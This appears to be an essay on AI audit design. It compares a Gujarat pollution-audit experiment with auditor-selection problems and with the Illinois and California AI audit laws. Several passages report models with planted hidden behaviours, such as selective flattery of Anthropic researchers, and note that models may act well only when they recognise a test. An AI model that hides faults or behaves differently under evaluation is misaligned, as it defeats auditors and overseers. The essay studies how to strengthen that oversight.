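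Repeating an audit helps only when the method sometimes succeeds. In one set of AuditBench models, chat alone identified a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. At that rate, 16 more independent runs would have about a 64 per cent chance of finding it, though the right answer would be one of 160 guesses. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, more runs of the same test won't reveal the fault. One of the planted behaviours is similarly conditional. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely exposed this. When the investigator had the model write the user's side of the conversation, with a helper supplying prompts, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

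The tasks in ImpossibleBench could have the same weakness, since a capable model may notice that the tests contradict the instructions and suspect that it is being tested. An auditor can make tests look more like ordinary work, or try to alter the model's activations so that it acts as it would in normal use, an approach that Hua and colleagues explored in 2025. The tax company can also estimate how often its audits find faults. It could train copies of its model with known faults, using the same kind of reinforcement learning as the original, and ask auditors who don't know the faults to find them.

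## Who should choose the evaluator?

Even a skilled auditor may not help much if the company being audited controls the audit. The tax company hires its auditors, pays them and decides which of their reports its customers see. If it prefers auditors who give high marks, the marks customers see will be too high, even if every auditor is honest.

### Five honest auditors

Suppose a company's tax model deserves a score of 78 out of 100, but customers will trust it only if an outside auditor gives it at least 80. Each auditor's score is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The company asks several auditors to score the model and publishes only the highest score.

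| Auditors asked | Average published score | Chance that it reaches 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.0 | 25% |
| 3 | 80.5 | 58% |
| 5 | 81.5 | 77% |

This is the winner's curse, applied to auditors instead of models. The same five reports would be good evidence if the company had to publish them all, because their average would have a standard error of 1.3 points and would reach 80 only 7 per cent of the time.

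Auditors can also differ consistently in how strictly they grade. One may accept an answer with a minor omission while another marks it wrong, and both standards may be defensible. Suppose these consistent differences account for half the variance in the scores. The highest of five scores is 3.5 points too high on average, and half of that excess comes from the auditor's usual leniency. If the company hires the same auditor next year, it can expect a score of about 79.7 without getting scores from any other auditors.

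Auditors will notice that strict ones lose clients, which gives the rest a reason to become more lenient. Even if the auditors in a market are honest at first, they may not stay that way.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when companies can no longer choose their own auditors. Since 1996, factories with a high potential for pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the regulator, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Auditors needed a certificate, could lose it for a false report, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Despite these rules, plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in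 the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half of them, chosen at random, came under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits.
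4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old rules. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors at these plants had reported 93 per cent of readings as within the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the repeat readings exceeded it. The auditors had put 73 per cent of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. Only 19 per cent of the repeat readings fell in that range, so the plants can't simply have been aiming for it.

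Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. The change in reporting therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

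Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than 3 points, which could be chance. The average depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

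The new rules were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but the researchers didn't randomise its introduction. They also argue that the rules depend on each other. A generous fee does little if a plant can secretly pay the auditor more, as do repeat measurements if plants can still seek out lenient auditors.

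### What carries over to AI

A regulator could assign AI auditors and pay them from a common fund, regardless of what it wanted them to measure. The supply of auditors is a bigger obstacle. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year, and more firms wanted to join the experiment than were needed. Far fewer organisations can examine a leading AI model, and some of their staff will have worked for the developer or hope to. Choosing at random from, say, three such organisations would give less protection than it did in Gujarat.

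Access is also harder to arrange. A pollution auditor needs access to a chimney and a drain, while an AI auditor may need an unreleased model, its training data and the company's safety methods. Each extra auditor is another person who could leak these, so developers have a legitimate reason to want some say in who gets access.

Checking a measurement by repeating it requires an agreed way to measure. In Gujarat, two teams could test the same drain for the same pollutant with the same equipment, typically about ten days apart. AI tests can give very different results when only the prompt changes, as they did for GPT-5 in ImpossibleBench. If two evaluators disagree, one may be dishonest, or they may just have written different prompts. A second team could rerun the first team's test on the same model with the same prompts. This would expose invented or careless results, but not a poor test.

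Planted faults are another way to check AI auditors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it. This is difficult with a factory's emissions but possible with models, because researchers already train copies with known faults. A regulator could mix these copies into an auditor's work and pay more for a higher detection rate. But auditors might then become good mainly at finding planted faults.

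Auditors in the experiment still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its cleaning equipment only on the day of the visit. An AI developer could similarly give auditors a version of its model with stricter instructions or filters than customers get. Auditors can reduce that risk by testing the public product without notice, although a model that can detect tests may still behave better during them.

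The factories also had reason to care what the auditors wrote, because in the year before the experiment the regulator had cited about a quarter of them for violations and cut off water or electricity to about one in ten. Accurate reports would probably have changed much less if the regulator had not penalized violations.

### The laws in Illinois and California

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, these developers must hire an auditor every year.

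California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, regulates AI auditors but doesn't require any company to hire one. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct certain AI audits without joining a state register, according to the final text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois | California (AB 1405) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | Researchers, at random | The developer | Not prescribed, but the auditor must be on the register |
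| Who pays? | A central pool | The developer; the fee can't depend on the result | Not prescribed; reasonable payment is allowed |
| What access does the auditor get? | Visits to the plant | All materials reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | Not prescribed, but the auditor must report gaps |
| Who sees the report? | The plant and the regulator | The public and the state, after the developer's redactions | The audited company |
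| What does the auditor check? | Emissions | Compliance with the act, and internal controls | Controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law |
| Who checks the auditor? | Engineers, who repeat 20% of readings | No routine check | The state, which may investigate complaints and remove the auditor |

Illinois forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and it forbids fees that depend on the result. But next year's contract can still depend on this year's report. Duflo and colleagues cite evidence from credit ratings that the prospect of future business matters. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated, the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

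The Illinois act makes it harder to hide a bad report, because the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. However, the act doesn't address a developer that dismisses its auditor before the report is finished, or one that sounds out several auditors before hiring any. The developer also decides what to redact, although it must describe and justify the redactions where it safely can. The Attorney General can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact that copy too.

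California's rules on conflicts of interest are more detailed. Auditors can't review systems they helped to build, or assign someone who worked on the matter for the client in the previous 12 months. The law bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit, so someone who hopes to work for the company afterwards still has a reason to please it. An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from accepting such a job for a year after the audit.

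### Checking the procedure or the test

In Illinois, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer complied with the act, which includes following the developer's own safety framework. The developer writes this framework and so decides how to recognise a dangerous capability and what to do about one. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the audit as a move from asking companies to document their processes to making them show that the processes work as intended.

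That is better than taking a company's word for it, but a process can work as intended and still rely on a bad test. Suppose the tax company's framework requires every model to pass its honesty test about invented sections of the tax code. An auditor can confirm that the company ran the test, recorded the result and released only models that passed, but this would not show whether those models were honest.

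The act allows a more ambitious audit. The section that auditors must check also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and a careful auditor might want to examine the evaluations behind any statement about that risk. But the act doesn't require auditors to run their own tests, and its right of access refers to "materials" without mentioning the model.

Penalising developers for breaking their own frameworks may also encourage them to promise less. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, so a vague framework is safer for a company than a precise one. The act limits this by requiring developers to publish and justify any material change to their frameworks. A first penalty would be at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered, so public embarrassment may be the stronger sanction.

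### Proposals for deeper evaluation

A second California law, SB 813, comes closer to evaluating the models themselves. According to Senator McNerney's office, it takes effect on 1 January and creates a voluntary system in which independent verification organisations assess AI systems. In July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed an earlier version of the bill, in which a state commission would write minimum and advanced standards. The minimum standards would cover compliance with the law, and the advanced ones would cover a system's safety and reliability in operation, including whether its remaining risks were acceptable. A company that expects to do badly can decline a voluntary assessment, so the companies that take part may be safer than average.

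The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also describes a proposal that Anthropic published in June 2026 for a law requiring developers of advanced AI to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted risk reports. It would publish its own review, including any disagreement with the developer's risk estimate and an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its concerns, including any about the developer's conduct during the review.

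Compared with the Illinois act, this proposal gives the evaluator more access and more freedom to publish, and has it judge the risk as well as the paperwork. But each developer would still hire its own evaluator and could choose one whose methods tend to find little, which the freedom to publish would not correct.

Voluntary promises have the same weakness. In September 2026, a voluntary White House accord provided for an external auditor, and Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let embedded evaluators work inside their companies. A company can withdraw a promise it made freely, so an evaluator who displeases it risks losing access.

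Outsiders sometimes carry out useful audits without the company's invitation. The Assembly committee notes that audits of AI systems have often followed journalism or public complaints. In 2020, for example, Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces over Black ones, and the company later confirmed it. The company hadn't chosen these users, so it couldn't have picked them for their leniency. But they could examine only the product's output, and outsiders can't detect a fault in a model that the company uses only internally.

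### Objections to compulsory audits

Critics of the state laws doubt that anyone yet knows how to do these audits. In Illinois, the Senate Republican leader John Curran said nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from becoming an auditor. Legislators then clarified who may carry out audits, but the trade association TechNet still objected, saying the state would be requiring private actors to make "highly subjective determinations", according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier version of the registry bill premature because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors.

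Supporters point to financial audits, which businesses depend on. The Illinois legislator Daniel Didech argued that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the work, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. That is plausible for internal controls, which accounting firms have long examined, but less so for hidden objectives or deception, since even the best tools in AuditBench often missed planted behaviours. Illinois postponed the start from 2027 to 2028, leaving about 18 months from the signing to build expertise.

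Cost seems a weaker objection for the companies that Illinois covers, since even a $2 million audit would take only 0.4 per cent of the smallest one's revenue. Evidence from Gujarat suggests that unusually cheap audits are more worrying than expensive ones. But skilled people are scarce, and while they are confirming that a company followed its framework, they can't look for faults in its models.

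Security rules can also weaken an audit. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on site and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. These limits may be reasonable for a method that would help someone build a weapon, but an auditor without notes or copies will find it harder to defend an unwelcome conclusion later. The developer's security staff and the auditor could agree beforehand on which records the auditor may keep in a sealed archive on site.

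An audit result also becomes a proxy once customers or regulators rely on it. In Gujarat, the pressure to produce a good result showed in the figures just below the legal limit. If readers care only whether a developer has "substantially complied", developers will put their effort into the documents auditors ask for. Changing part of the examination each year would make this harder. So would private tests like those Truong and colleagues analyse, provided someone other than the developer holds the questions.

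### Dividing the choice

A public body could select auditors instead, but it has its own interests. A government that has promoted its AI companies, for example, may not welcome a damaging report. Companies can also influence the body that sets the standards. In the version of SB 813 that the Assembly committee analysed, businesses that develop or deploy AI would have had two of the commission's seven seats.

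One compromise is to let the developer reject one name from an approved list and then draw the auditor at random from the rest. Suppose the list has five auditors with the lasting differences in strictness from the first example, and the tax company knows how lenient each of them is. If it chooses freely, it gains 2.5 points on average. If it can only reject the strictest, it gains 0.6. The veto still lets a developer keep out an auditor it has good reason to distrust.

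A levy on developers could pay auditors a fixed fee. Illinois already makes large developers share the state's costs of administering its act. Until a law requires something like this, a company that wants buyers to believe its audits can limit its own power over the auditor. The tax company could sign a three-year contract that it can't cancel over an unfavourable report, announce the auditor and the tests before any results exist, and let the auditor publish directly. The auditor would have little to fear until the contract came up for renewal, and the company could remove that pressure too by agreeing at the outset not to renew it.
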